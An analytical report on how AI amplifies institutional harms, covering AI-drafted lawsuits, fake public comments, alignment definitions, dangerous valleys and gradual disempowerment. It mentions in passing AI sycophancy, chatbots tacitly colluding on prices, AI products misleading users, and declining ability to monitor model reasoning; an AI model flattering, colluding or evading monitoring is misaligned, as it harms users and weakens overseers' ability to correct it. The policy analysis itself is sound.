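People who can't afford a lawyer can file a lawsuit themselves, which American courts call filing *pro se*. For two decades, such lawsuits made up about 11% of federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) found that the share had reached 16.8% in the 2025 financial year. It rose most in cases that turn on a well-organised account of events, such as civil rights and consumer credit, and hardly at all in patent or securities cases. They also tested 1,600 complaints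 with an AI detector, which found AI-generated text in 1% of complaints from 2023 and 18% from early 2026.

Everyone got access to ChatGPT at once, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) instead uses prisoners' petitions, since few prisoners can use a chatbot. Across 89 federal districts, self-representation rose 6.6 points more outside prison than among prisoners. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that AI does not explain all of the rise. Allowing for earlier trends lowers Zhang and colleagues' estimate to 5.7 points, so those trends account for only about a seventh of the original estimate.

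More people are reaching court, but their success rate has not improved. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) looked for complaints with several marks of AI writing: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse and an unusually varied vocabulary. The table covers complaints written without a court form in civil rights and similar cases. It compares those above and below a threshold that he set using documents from before ChatGPT.

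| Measure | Marks of AI | No clear marks of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Plaintiff's first case in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The last row rests on three wins in 47 judgments for the AI group, so the difference could easily be chance. The gap in dismissals is more reliable, but it doesn't show that using a chatbot harms a good case. AI may lead people to bring weak claims they would once have dropped, and many recent cases are still open. Cohen-Sasson concludes that people have gained access to drafting, which is different from access to a remedy.

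Even so, more people who sue without a lawyer may be getting settlements. The average number of self-represented suits per quarter rose from 4,152 before ChatGPT to 6,423 afterwards. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports that about 20% of such cases used to settle and about 23% do now. If those shares apply to the same suits, settlements rose from roughly 830 to 1,480 a quarter. But a defendant may settle a weak case to avoid the cost of fighting it, so some plaintiffs are paid for persistence rather than merit.

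Defence lawyers say the new pleadings are costly because they are sophisticated enough to need a full answer, but their flaws make that answer slow to prepare (*The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs*, 2026). Mortgage companies report invented citations and long-discredited arguments (Lee, 2026, *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain*).

AI-assisted filings are adding to courts' workload. Shah and Levy counted the motions, responses, orders and hearings entered in court records. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were generating 158% more of these entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. The cases were not ending sooner, and only Congress can create more federal judgeships. Mach (2026), in *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*, reports that Justice Susan Griffin of British Columbia's Court of Appeal gave that warning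 in October 2026. Lawyers add to the load too. Wilkins (2026), in *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad*, reports that three Florida appeal judges criticised a lawyer for "frivolous, scattershot arguments" written with AI.

British public bodies face a similar rise in the number and length of complaints, with no extra budget. TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'* calls the result an "AI clog". Delays at a court or complaints office hurt everyone who depends on it, including people with strong claims.

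Georgetown Law objects to calling these litigants a burden, since they are using the only help they can afford. That is a fair point about individuals such as Zhong, a software engineering manager suing over alleged discrimination against Asian American university applicants. He told Law360 Pulse, in *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, that AI was "a game changer" for someone without legal training whose second language is English. But courts still have to read what he and thousands of others file.

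AI works better for bank complaints than for lawsuits, probably because a bank can grant relief whenever it wants a dispute to end, and a clear account of the problem makes that easier. A judge has to decide whether the law provides a remedy and whether the facts support it, and better writing changes neither the law nor the facts. Patients' appeals against insurers look more like bank complaints, since insurers already reverse most of the refusals that patients contest.

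### Reporters and Community Notes

Journalists have used AI to search collections too large to go through by hand. In 2023 The New York Times trained a tool to look for bomb craters in satellite images of southern Gaza, where Israel had told civilians to go for safety. Reporters checked the results themselves and identified 208 craters that 2,000-pound bombs had probably made. In Chicago, the Invisible Institute, a non-profit newsroom, used machine learning to search thousands of police misconduct files. The newsroom found 54 complaints about the handling of missing-person cases that the police had filed under other headings, and the resulting series won a Pulitzer Prize in 2024.

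Both projects depended on records that journalists could get. Satellite companies sell their images, and the Chicago files became available after litigation. The reporters who investigated Amsterdam's Smart Check could analyse it only because they had obtained the model and its data.

Community Notes lets X's users correct misleading posts, and its ranking rule tries to prevent either political side from controlling it. The software predicts how each user will rate a note:

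rating = overall average + user's generosity + note's quality + (user's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

It estimates all these values from past ratings. If only left-leaning users like a note, the last term explains their approval and the note's estimated quality stays low. X shows the note when this estimate is high enough, which usually requires approval from people who have disagreed before.

Weyl and colleagues write that people across the political spectrum trust community notes, and that the notes roughly halve resharing. The halving applies only after a note appears. Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, found that reposts fell by about 46% after that point, but by only about 12% over the whole life of a post. These figures imply that around three-quarters of the reposts a post would get without a note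 happen before the note appears.

AI could shorten the delay before notes appear. In July 2025 X began letting AI systems write notes, though human users still decide which ones appear. But X also owns the notes system. When notes contradicted claims about Ukraine's president in February 2025, Musk said that governments and the media were gaming the system and that he would fix it.

### Lobbying, elections and suppliers

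The people these checks are meant to restrain can also produce text in bulk. American agencies must consider public comments on many proposed rules. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on whether to repeal its rules on equal treatment of internet traffic. New York's attorney general later found that about 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies to support repeal had produced 8.5 million of them, and a 19-year-old student who opposed repeal had produced 7.7 million.

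Investigators could detect many of those comments because they repeated the same phrases, a clue that language models remove. In an experiment, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent more than 7,000 state legislators emails written by either people or GPT-3. The response rate was less than two percentage points lower for the GPT-3 emails.

In 2025 the air-quality agency for the Los Angeles region considered rules to phase out gas heaters. According to the Los Angeles Times, it received more than 20,000 opposing messages through CiviClick, a company that sells AI tools for advocacy campaigns. The agency's board rejected the rules seven to five. Nobody can tell whether the messages changed a vote, and some may have come from residents who truly objected. That uncertainty is itself harmful, because officials who can't distinguish real opinion from manufactured opinion may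 start to ignore both.

AI companies also spend money to influence who writes the rules. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025. It opposes a patchwork of state AI laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards, and The New York Times reported that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections. These sums total about half of the FTC's annual budget. Some of the money supports opposing sides, so the companies partly offset each other, but consumers and tenants have no comparable fund.

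Governments also depend on the same companies for their tools. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1 for a year. The low price makes adoption easy and may make leaving expensive later. Access can also end quickly. Weyl and colleagues describe how the US government ordered Anthropic in mid-2026 to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models, and the company disabled them for every customer within hours. A foreign regulator or newsroom that relied on those models would have lost them through no fault of its own. Open-weight models avoid this risk because a supplier can't withdraw a downloaded copy, but they are some months behind the best models.

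### The narrow corridor

*The Narrow Corridor* (2019), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, offers a theory of why checks on the state have to keep growing. It compares the power of the state with the power of society, meaning people's ability to organise, protest, vote and hold officials to account. A state much stronger than society becomes what the book calls a Despotic Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. A state too weak to keep order or provide services is an Absent Leviathan. Liberty survives in a corridor between the two, where a capable state faces a society able to restrain it.

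To stay in the corridor, society must become better at watching the state whenever the state becomes better at taxing, policing and recording. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay where she is. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) tries to measure it by scoring the state and society in each country over time. India ends with 8.5 for the state and 8.0 for society, while Somalia scores 2.6 and 4.6. China leaves the corridor after 1949 and Iran after 1979. The results closely match Acemoglu and Robinson's book, but this is weak confirmation because the language models probably learned about the book in training.

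Bullock and colleagues apply the theory to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that performs as well as highly skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. They expect it to push in both directions. A state could use it to watch people in detail and centralise decisions, as the Chinese police purchases suggest. But if individuals and private groups had the same abilities, they could overwhelm a state that adapts slowly. The flood of court filings is a mild example of the second danger, and it damages the courts, which society needs to restrain the state. Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) compares widely available AI with the printing press, which led to civil wars before it helped to produce the modern state.

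They propose strengthening both sides at once through privacy technology, human oversight inside agencies and new ways for citizens to take part in decisions. A weaker government does not necessarily make a freer society, and regulators need the backing of a capable state.

The theory fits firms less well. A company can act as part of society when it refuses a government's demands, as Anthropic did, but it can also weaken the state's ability to protect the public when it funds campaigns against regulation. Counting both as "society's power" would hide the question that matters for faithful AI, which is whether the people a firm or state harms can stop it. For example, a country could be well inside the corridor while its landlords overcharge their tenants.

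### Myerson on local institutions

In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Roger Myerson, who shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics, gives a different reason to expect an imbalance. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, which separated "networkers" from "caretakers". Networkers could work from home because they received information, applied their knowledge to it and sent out more. Caretakers had to be physically present. AI threatens networkers most, since in principle developers can train it for any job that a person can do over the internet.

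Earlier technology replaced muscle with motors, while the telegraph and its successors made office work more valuable. Myerson suggests that the large, educated middle class this created may have helped democracy to spread. If AI cuts the cost of administration, large corporations and government departments can grow while fewer people direct them. Those organisations would also employ fewer people who could refuse an order or leak a document.

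Myerson wants societies to reinforce the local foundations of their political institutions. In earlier work he argued that elected local governments let politicians show that they can govern well, which creates credible rivals to national leaders. He also suggests taxing AI to subsidise human education. Acemoglu expressed a related worry in an interview with Fortune (2026), saying that the growing separation between educated and working-class people had destroyed "the communal roots of liberal democracy".

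The argument about jobs is a forecast, and Myerson acknowledges that all such predictions are informed speculation. The case for local institutions also has a practical difficulty, because local bodies are close to the people they serve but often have the fewest staff to deal with a flood of messages, as in Los Angeles. More than 200 American counties have no local news source. AI can help a small newsroom read council papers, but somebody has to know the town well enough to ask the right questions.

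### What would show balance or imbalance

General indices are too coarse to show whether AI magnifies the faults of institutions. *Institutions, Technology, and Prosperity* (Acemoglu, 2025) uses the World Bank's Rule of Law index to measure how far laws constrain arbitrary economic and political power, though Acemoglu acknowledges that any such broad measure is open to criticism. A national score would not have revealed Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme. More specific measures would be easier to interpret.

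| What to measure | Evidence of balance | Evidence of imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| Results for people who object | More of them get relief | More of them file, with no more relief |
| Decisions nobody contests | Auditors sample them and correct errors | Only contested errors come to light |
| Time from harm to correction | Falls as AI speeds up the harmful activity | Stays at several years |
| Watchdogs' resources and access | Grow with the activity they oversee | Stay flat or shrink |
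| Control of the watchdogs' tools | They can test them and change supplier | They depend on a company they regulate |

The number of AI tools in government does not show whether AI is correcting institutional faults or magnifying them, because the same agency may use one tool to audit a bank and another to pursue benefit claimants. A rise in complaints is equally ambiguous, because it may mean that people are more willing to complain or that firms are treating them worse.

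Researchers can already track the first measure for bank complaints and federal lawsuits, where public databases record how each case ended. Decisions that nobody contests are much harder to study, because outsiders can examine a sample only if the firm or agency hands over its files. These include an insurer's refusal that a patient accepts and a debt that a benefit claimant pays without asking how the agency calculated it.

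## Whether this is an alignment problem or a governance problem

Courts and legislators were dealing with insurers that refuse valid claims long before language models existed, so some researchers think AI alignment is the wrong heading for such harms. Others think alignment research will make the harms worse if it ignores them. The label affects who has to act. If this is an alignment problem, AI developers should build systems that weigh the interests of people other than their operators. If it is a governance problem, developers can concentrate on making systems do what their operators want, while legislatures, regulators and courts restrain the operators.

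### What "alignment" means

Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, sort definitions of alignment into three groups. Minimal definitions require only that a system serve a particular person or organisation. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a well-known one in 2018. On his definition, an AI system is aligned as long as it tries to carry out its operator's wishes, even if it misunderstands them. Maximal definitions require a system to do what is morally right, or to follow human values in general. Hazard-focused definitions are about avoiding disasters. Andrew Critch and David Krueger, for example, call a very powerful system misaligned if humanity could not survive its deployment.

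Suppose an insurer wants to refuse nursing care that its patients are entitled to, and its AI program helps it do so. The program is aligned under the minimal definition but misaligned under the maximal one. The hazard-focused definition barely applies, since the program does not threaten human survival. People can therefore agree on all the facts of the case and still disagree about whether this is an alignment problem.

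There is a good case for defining alignment minimally, as a system following its operator. Engineers can test for alignment in this sense, but they can't test which outcomes are right, and people with opposed politics can work on it together. Governance also depends on it, because a regulator who orders a bank to stop discriminating achieves little if the bank can't make its software comply.

LaCroix thinks this leaves out too much. He borrows from economics the idea of a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out. An AI agent can fail because its objective poorly represents what the principal wanted, or because the principal can't see what it is doing. It can also fail because several principals want different things, and LaCroix counts the people a system affects as principals, along with its owners. The three failures can occur separately. OpenAI's flattering update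 of April 2025 involved the second failure, since no test in the release process measured sycophancy. In the later years of Robodebt, the ministers in charge knew about the false debts and the system did what the department wanted, so only the third failure remained.

The failures can also make one another worse. In LaCroix's example of predictive policing, software trained on biased arrest records treats arrests as a stand-in for crime, which hides the bias from the people using it. The communities it affects most are the least able to get it corrected. He concludes that design alone can't solve alignment, and that institutions have to keep managing it by deciding who sets objectives and how people can contest them. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) reaches a similar view, comparing alignment to governing self-interested people, a task that is never finished.

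A broad definition has drawbacks too. If a tenant and a landlord disagree about the rent, calling this "misalignment" adds little to "conflict of interest" and may suggest that AI researchers have special competence to settle the matter. But a narrow definition can make research that mainly benefits operators look like a public service. Guest and colleagues avoid both problems by using a minimal definition, in which a system should serve its developer, while still advising governments and charities to be selective about which alignment work they fund. Companies will pay for research that makes their products more useful, so public money does more good where it reduces accidents and misuse.

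### Rules on how organisations use AI

On the ordinary governance view, the harms are externalities, which governments have known how to deal with for a century. They can tax an activity, ban it, license it or make the operator liable for damage, all without developing a theory of human values or building one into a machine.

Dhar and Sedoc want governments to regulate the use of AI because they do not believe anyone can guarantee how the technology itself will behave. In their work on stock valuation, they found that each new model brings surprises. OpenAI's latest model at the time was meant to be less sycophantic, but its firmer views also made it more pessimistic about financial markets. They base their proposal on finance, where American regulators fined many brokers and banks in the 1990s for failing their clients. New laws followed over the next decades, and firms created compliance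 departments to catch foreseeable harms. Dhar and Sedoc expect the same for AI, with different rules for each use. A companion app might have to check ages, set boundaries on the relationship and detect users at risk, while a financial product might have to disclose how much its answers vary.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related argument about misuse. Because a request for a persuasive email doesn't reveal whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, they would put much of the defence in places such as email filters, where more of the context is visible.

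The earlier cases strongly support this position. Existing law covered price-fixing by landlords who shared software, and in the Dutch childcare benefits affair a fairer repayment rule would have helped families far more than a fairer model.

However, rules on use work only if the rule-maker is willing to restrain the operator, and in the Dutch case and in Robodebt the operator was the state. Some harmful conduct also breaks no rule, as when merchants' chatbots learn to avoid a price war without any agreement. Disclosing variance, one of Dhar and Sedoc's main proposals, would show how reliably a system works. This would help an investor who depends on the answers, but would do much less for a patient whose insurer uses a perfectly consistent program to end payments on day 17.

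### Adding a charge to the model

The illustrative model from the start of the report can put the two positions side by side. In it, an operator gains b from each unit of an activity, pays costs that depend on c, and harms other people by h per unit. Suppose a government now charges the operator t per unit. The operator expands until one more unit brings in no more than it costs, so

x = (b − t)/c.

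The charge moves money from the operator to the public, so it cancels out of the total. Total welfare becomes

((b − t)/c) × ((b + t)/2 − h).

When t is below b, the sign depends on the second bracket, which is positive only if t is greater than 2h − b. In the very harmful example, b is 10 and h is 8, so the charge t has to exceed 6. The table shows that example with the older AI (c = 2) and the better AI (c = 1).

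| Charge per unit (t) | Activity, older AI | Total welfare, older AI | Activity, better AI | Total welfare, better AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −15 | 10 | −30 |
| 4 | 3 | −3 | 6 | −6 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

A charge of 4 removes four-fifths of the loss, but better AI still doubles what remains, from −3 to −6. Amplification stops being harmful only when the charge exceeds 6.

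Now suppose there is no charge, but the AI system that chooses x counts part of the harm to other people as a cost to the operator. If it gives that harm a weight of one half, it subtracts 4 per unit and chooses the same x as under a charge of 4. With a weight of 1, it chooses the same x as under a charge of 8. In the model, then, governance and social alignment are two ways of setting the amount subtracted per unit.

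In practice, a charge and a weight inside an AI model differ in what they require people to know. A regulator who sets a charge has to estimate the average harm and count the units. An AI system that sees each case could in principle treat harmless and harmful cases differently, which a flat charge can't do. But a charge is public and raises money that could compensate the victims. The weight is hard for outsiders to see, and whoever trains the model can change it.

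Both also have to survive the operator's opposition. The operator would gain 24 from abolishing a charge of 8 with the older AI and 48 with the better one, so better AI doubles the amount it could profitably spend on lobbying. Removing a full weight on harm from its own model would gain the operator 16 with the older AI and 32 with the better one. If the charge were abolished, the public would lose 40 with the older AI and 80 with the better one, which is more than the operator would gain. But if thousands of people share that loss, none of them has much reason to pay for lobbying against it.

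The two camps disagree about who can set the weight and keep it in place when operators help choose the rule-makers, even if they agree on what the weight should be. A developer that sells to many operators could build it in before a legislature acts, as long as customers can't switch to a more obedient model. A legislature can bind every operator at once, but AI companies now spend heavily to influence it.

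### Dangerous valleys and bad principals

Making AI systems more obedient can increase harm if the institutions around them stay the same. Guest and colleagues describe two ways this could happen.

They call the first the dangerous valley. Suppose a developer would earn $100 million by releasing a system, nobody else would gain, and an accident would cost the developer $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion.

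| Chance of an accident | Developer's expected result from release | Does it release? | Expected result for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −$100 million | No | 0 |
| 5% | +$50 million | Yes | −$400 million |
| 0.5% | +$95 million | Yes | +$50 million |

Alignment research that cuts the risk from 20% to 5% makes society worse off, because the system becomes safe enough for the developer to release while still being too dangerous for everyone else. Further research would fix this by cutting the risk below 1%. A law that made the developer pay for the whole accident would also fix it, since the developer would then release the system only if the risk were below 1%. But a developer worth $3 billion can't pay $10 billion, so liability would deter it only when the risk was above about 3.3%. This is one reason to prefer licences, which Guest and colleagues recommend.

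The second is the bad principal problem. If the party a system serves wants to misuse it, better alignment helps that party do so, as when a totalitarian government uses AI for mass surveillance. Guest and colleagues suggest that governments deny malicious actors the means to build powerful systems, for example by licensing developers and controlling access to large computing clusters. They also suggest that developers guard their models against theft, and that governments might also limit the release of the most powerful ones.

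These remedies would work better against terrorists than against the operators in most of the earlier cases. UnitedHealth, Facebook and the Dutch tax authority would all have passed a test for malice. They were large, mostly lawful organisations that gained from a harm they had not set out to cause. A government that runs a licensing system is also unlikely to refuse itself a licence. Guest and colleagues note that "misuse" could reasonably include a well-meaning principal's mistakes. Misuse in that sense is much more common, and keeping the technology from bad people would prevent little of it.

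### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues go further and argue that alignment and governance cannot be dealt with separately. They argue that governance has depended on human participation, which AI may replace. They call the resulting loss of human influence gradual disempowerment.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the facts that household spending makes up about 70% of American output and that pay for work has stayed near 60% of it for over a century. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want an income, and because the drinker has one too, usually from a job. Nobody supplying the coffee has to care about the drinker's welfare. The economy serves people fairly well because people do the work and spend the money. The paper calls this implicit alignment, to distinguish it from deliberate steering through votes, strikes and boycotts.

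Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to others. AI could compete with people at nearly all mental work. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms to replace workers with AI, because a firm that insists on human oversight will be slower than one that doesn't. Regulation adds to the pressure, since employers pay income and social security taxes on human workers and must follow safety rules that have few equivalents for AI. People may also stop training for work they expect machines to take, which would speed up the change.

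Disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps on state payments, but lose their influence over what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Losing influence in one area makes it harder to keep in others. Companies that no longer need workers can use their profits to shape laws and public opinion, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to citizens. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers is not enough, and admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

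No country has yet replaced most of its workers, so the evidence comes from analogies. Edelman and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue and have often neglected their citizens despite great wealth. Norway, however, found oil after it had become a democracy and has shared the proceeds widely. This suggests that a government's independence from workers' taxes is most dangerous where other checks are already weak. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, compared ordinary people to monarchs, who once owned everything and held absolute power, but many of whom ended up as figureheads with little room to act. The analogy is imperfect because English and French kings lost their powers partly through civil war and revolution, which were not gradual.

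### Whether aligned AI would warn people in time

Tom Davidson, a co-author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, replies in detail in his rough notes, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*. He thinks the convincing versions of the scenario either depend on AI that is misaligned in the ordinary sense or end with a few people in control. If AI does what people want, he sees no good reason why everyone should lose.

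On the economy, Davidson points out that someone will own the machines. Suppose a country produces 100 units of income a year, of which 60 go to workers and 40 to owners. AI raises output to 300 while wages fall to 15, so owners receive 285. A tax of about 16% on the owners' income would replace all the lost wages. Davidson thinks governments could tax AI earnings at more than 50% if they had to. On culture, he expects people to go on choosing what they watch and read, even if machines make all of it, and to copy people who have visibly become happier through their choices. On the state, he doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would compete so recklessly that they lost control themselves, because truthful and very capable AI assistants would tell them where they were heading.

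He guesses that total disempowerment despite technically successful alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also disputes the assumption that handing decisions to AI is a loss. He argues that people are selfish and often incompetent, so it might be a serious mistake to keep an AI that really shared their aims from making decisions.

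This is a good answer to the claim that all of humanity could lose control to its own institutions. It is a much weaker answer to the argument about faithful AI, because Davidson concedes that owners, executives and officials could keep their power while other people lose theirs, without anybody planning it. The tax in the example is affordable, but a government would still have to want to collect it. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on a state payment has nothing to fall back on if it stops.

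He is confident in truthful advisers, but truthful human advisers have not always prevented harm. In Robodebt, an adviser reporting directly to the Cabinet might have changed the 2015 decision, but the ministers who later learned of the false debts carried on. Facebook mostly kept its engagement target despite its own researchers' warnings. Advice protects people well when those at risk receive it themselves, but a truthful warning to someone who gains from the harm may only help that person prepare a defence.

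Advisers for the people at risk look more promising, and Davidson suggests that everyone could have an AI that represents their political interests. But people would have to want a candid one, and when Ibrahim and colleagues let participants choose between unlabelled chatbots, more than half kept the flattering one. Davidson takes seriously the possibility that people would choose AI that misleads them. In the version of this scenario he finds most persuasive, about 20 companies build the leading models, several blocs of countries compete, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt the models for sale. Most customers prefer products that play down the long-term risks, and dismiss studies showing that these products mislead them. He ended up finding the scenario more convincing than he had expected.

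Competition could keep people from following even good advice. One company might tell its AI to make it as strong as possible, while a rival gives the same instruction but adds that its human managers must stay in charge. If that condition slows decisions at all, the first company gains ground, and the rival's managers may know exactly what is happening and still feel unable to wait. Davidson replies that the leaders of both companies would prefer to stay in control, that there are few leaders to bring together, and that they would deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. This is plausible for a handful of AI companies under one government, but harder to apply to a market with thousands of landlords or online shops.

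Davidson's last point is that a coup might leave nobody able to respond, whereas a slow loss of influence gives people time to understand it and to use better AI against it. He therefore favours leaving most of the work until later. The cases partly support him, since courts, journalists and juries did eventually act, but they were sometimes slow. Robodebt continued for almost three years after newspapers had reported its false debts, although Australia's courts and press were free throughout. If the slow process weakens the institutions that would respond to it, waiting also makes a later response harder, which Davidson's argument leaves out. Waiting makes more sense for harms that are still speculative than for those that operators are causing now.

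### The people left out of the scenario

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a different objection to the gradual disempowerment scenario. He finds it strange that a society could slide towards catastrophe with almost no opposition. All of the scenario's many feedback loops make matters worse, but societies also produce feedback that slows change, such as strikes, lawsuits, new political movements and dislike of being managed by machines.

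Jedlička traces the omission to technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts. He prefers a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which a new technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. Their decision depends partly on what they expect. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if its finances were sound. Jedlička thinks expectations about AI could cause upheaval in the same way before the technology itself does. He calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

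Renters sued RealPage soon after journalists described its software, and welfare recipients took the Australian government to court, so a forecast that assumed they would simply pay would have been wrong. Kulveit and colleagues already recognise that people resist, but they worry that successful resistance depends on governments and employers needing the people who resist. Jedlička has shown that the path is unlikely to be smooth, but not that it will end well. Conflict could produce new labour laws, but it could also give a frightened government a reason to buy more surveillance.

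### Capitalism as the misalignment

The media scholar Nick Couldry argues that the problem starts before any operator chooses a goal. His Jacobin essay *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (November 2026) begins with two resignations in September. David Robinson left OpenAI and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because they no longer believed the companies took the risks to human survival seriously.

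That month OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that the company was losing its ability to monitor models by reading their reasoning. He proposed pacing work on AI that improves itself, not stopping it, and called such work "the only way to remain at the AI frontier". Couldry sees capitalism as the disease behind this reasoning. He thinks that when companies and states develop very powerful computing almost entirely for profit, national competition and efficiency, a deep conflict with human life is inevitable, and that the firms can't discuss it openly. He considers their use of almost all human writing as training data another form of the same predation.

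Competition does explain why a single firm finds restraint so difficult, as Meta argued about limits on teenagers' use. Profit also pays for campaigns against regulation. In the model's terms, Couldry has identified a reason the charge tends to stay too low.

Capitalism, though, is too broad a diagnosis for all these cases. Robodebt and the Dutch benefits affair had no shareholders, and the Chinese police departments that bought facial recognition answer to a Communist Party. Couldry's definition includes the pursuit of efficiency, which might cover an agency trying to save money, but it would then cover almost any organisation with a budget. Companies in the same economy also sometimes behave differently. Three weeks after Pachocki's article, OpenAI held back the model it had been about to release. A publicly owned AI company would still have managers with their own goals, and would still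 need someone outside it with the power to stop them.

### Paying for outcomes

If neither alignment nor governance can solve the problem alone, the remaining option is to change AI systems and institutions together. Edelman and colleagues make two proposals for institutions.

The first is an AI-run market intermediary, an agent that negotiates for a large group of consumers. An AI assistant company usually charges a subscription, which it earns whether or not its product improves anyone's life. The intermediary would instead pay the company according to how much the consumers benefited, judged by their own values. Similarly, a fitness provider might earn more when its members stayed healthy and less for signing up people who never came. Because the intermediary would buy for thousands of people, it would have bargaining power that a single customer lacks.

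Landlords who follow the same software gain because no tenant can bargain with all of them. A similar agent that negotiated for all the tenants in a district would restore some balance. This approach suits social media less well, because an intermediary that served only users would have no reason to pay for a feed that makes politics less hostile for everyone else.

Medicare Advantage insurers in the United States show the risk of relying on an intermediary. They contract with hospitals for millions of members, yet they profit when they refuse coverage and nobody contests it. A new intermediary would also have an operator with its own source of income, so patients would need some way of checking it.

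Measuring benefit is the other difficulty. An intermediary that relied on users' ratings would end up paying for flattery. Edelman and colleagues want to avoid this with thick models of value, which record why something matters to a person and separate lasting values from habits and impulses. They also suggest using these models to set higher taxes on activities that work against people, such as selling addictive products. Such a tax would resemble the charge in the illustrative model, and a regulator would also need to estimate h.

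Their own comparison of methods describes thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations. Their open questions include how to measure meaningful work without inviting manipulation, and how consumers and suppliers should share the risk when a benefit takes years to appear.

### Regulating at the speed of AI

The second proposal is for democratic institutions that can act as fast as the systems they oversee. Edelman and colleagues imagine a company whose AI obtains permits for a building project that displaces many people before they can object. Representative AI agents with a model of what residents value could negotiate conditions immediately and publish their reasons.

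The most developed part of this idea is moral graph elicitation, a method for collecting people's values. In a test of the method, participants considered how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is thinking about an abortion. A chatbot interviewed each person and asked what they would pay attention to when choosing an answer. Someone who began by wanting ChatGPT to quote the Bible might, on reflection, care about the girl having trusted mentors to talk to. Participants then judged whether moving from one value to another in that situation would make a person wiser. The researchers combined these judgments into a network to find the highest-ranked values. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

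That is an impressive level of agreement on a divisive question, but the participants had little at stake. Landlords and tenants may respect each other's reasons and still want different rents. Slow consultation also did not cause Robodebt or the Dutch affair, since nobody needed a better model of the public's values to see that a woman with no income owed no debt.

Speed would have mattered more in the dispute over teenagers' use of social media, which took years to settle. The best evidence for fast regulation comes from the market experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which automatic fines worked without anyone being consulted. Imposing the fines quickly was simple, but a real regulator would have the harder task of deciding beforehand what counts as collusion.

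Weyl and colleagues give an example of faster consultation from Taiwan. In 2014 protesters there occupied the legislature for three weeks over a trade deal with China, and volunteer programmers helped to calm the dispute. The programmers later used tools such as Pol.is, which groups people by opinion and looks for statements that win support across the groups. The government eventually brought such methods into a digital ministry under Audrey Tang, who had helped to create them. The methods worked with fairly simple software and a government that was willing to listen. Other countries may find that willingness harder to copy than the software.

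### The grand challenges

Weyl and colleagues want investment in "sociotechnical grand challenges". RadicalxChange counts 12 of them. The precedents they cite include the Bretton Woods conference, where 44 countries designed new economic institutions during the Second World War. Weyl and colleagues call the whole programme *reverse alignment*. A short forum post on it calls the idea plausible but warns that work on the foundations of society will be hard to get right.

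One of the challenges that bear directly on the earlier cases is a personhood credential, which would let people prove that they are real and unique without revealing who they are. With such credentials, the American regulator that was flooded with fake comments on internet rules could have discarded most of them, but it could not have identified sincere residents who had sent a message that a lobbying company wrote for them.

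Another is cryptography that lets people prove one fact about themselves without revealing anything else. A teenager could use a government identity document to show only that she is over 13, or an adult only that he is over 18. This would answer much of the complaint that the Meta settlement threatens adults' anonymity. Weyl and colleagues think the main obstacles are legal and social, because current laws mostly assume that people must either identify themselves or stay anonymous.

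A third would pay people for the data that AI companies train on. The companies say that nobody can work out what each text is worth. Weyl and colleagues reply that the companies already do this in part when they decide how much of each source to train on and measure how much more data would improve a model. Organisations like those that collect royalties for musicians could distribute the money. This would address Couldry's complaint about unpaid data, but it would not further restrict what companies do with the finished models.

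These proposals would help people identify themselves, organise and be paid. They would do little to stop an insurer from profiting when patients don't appeal, or a ministry from concealing legal advice. Those cases need more ordinary remedies, such as routine audits of uncontested decisions. The main obstacle is that the bodies that would have to order such remedies often benefit from the present arrangement.

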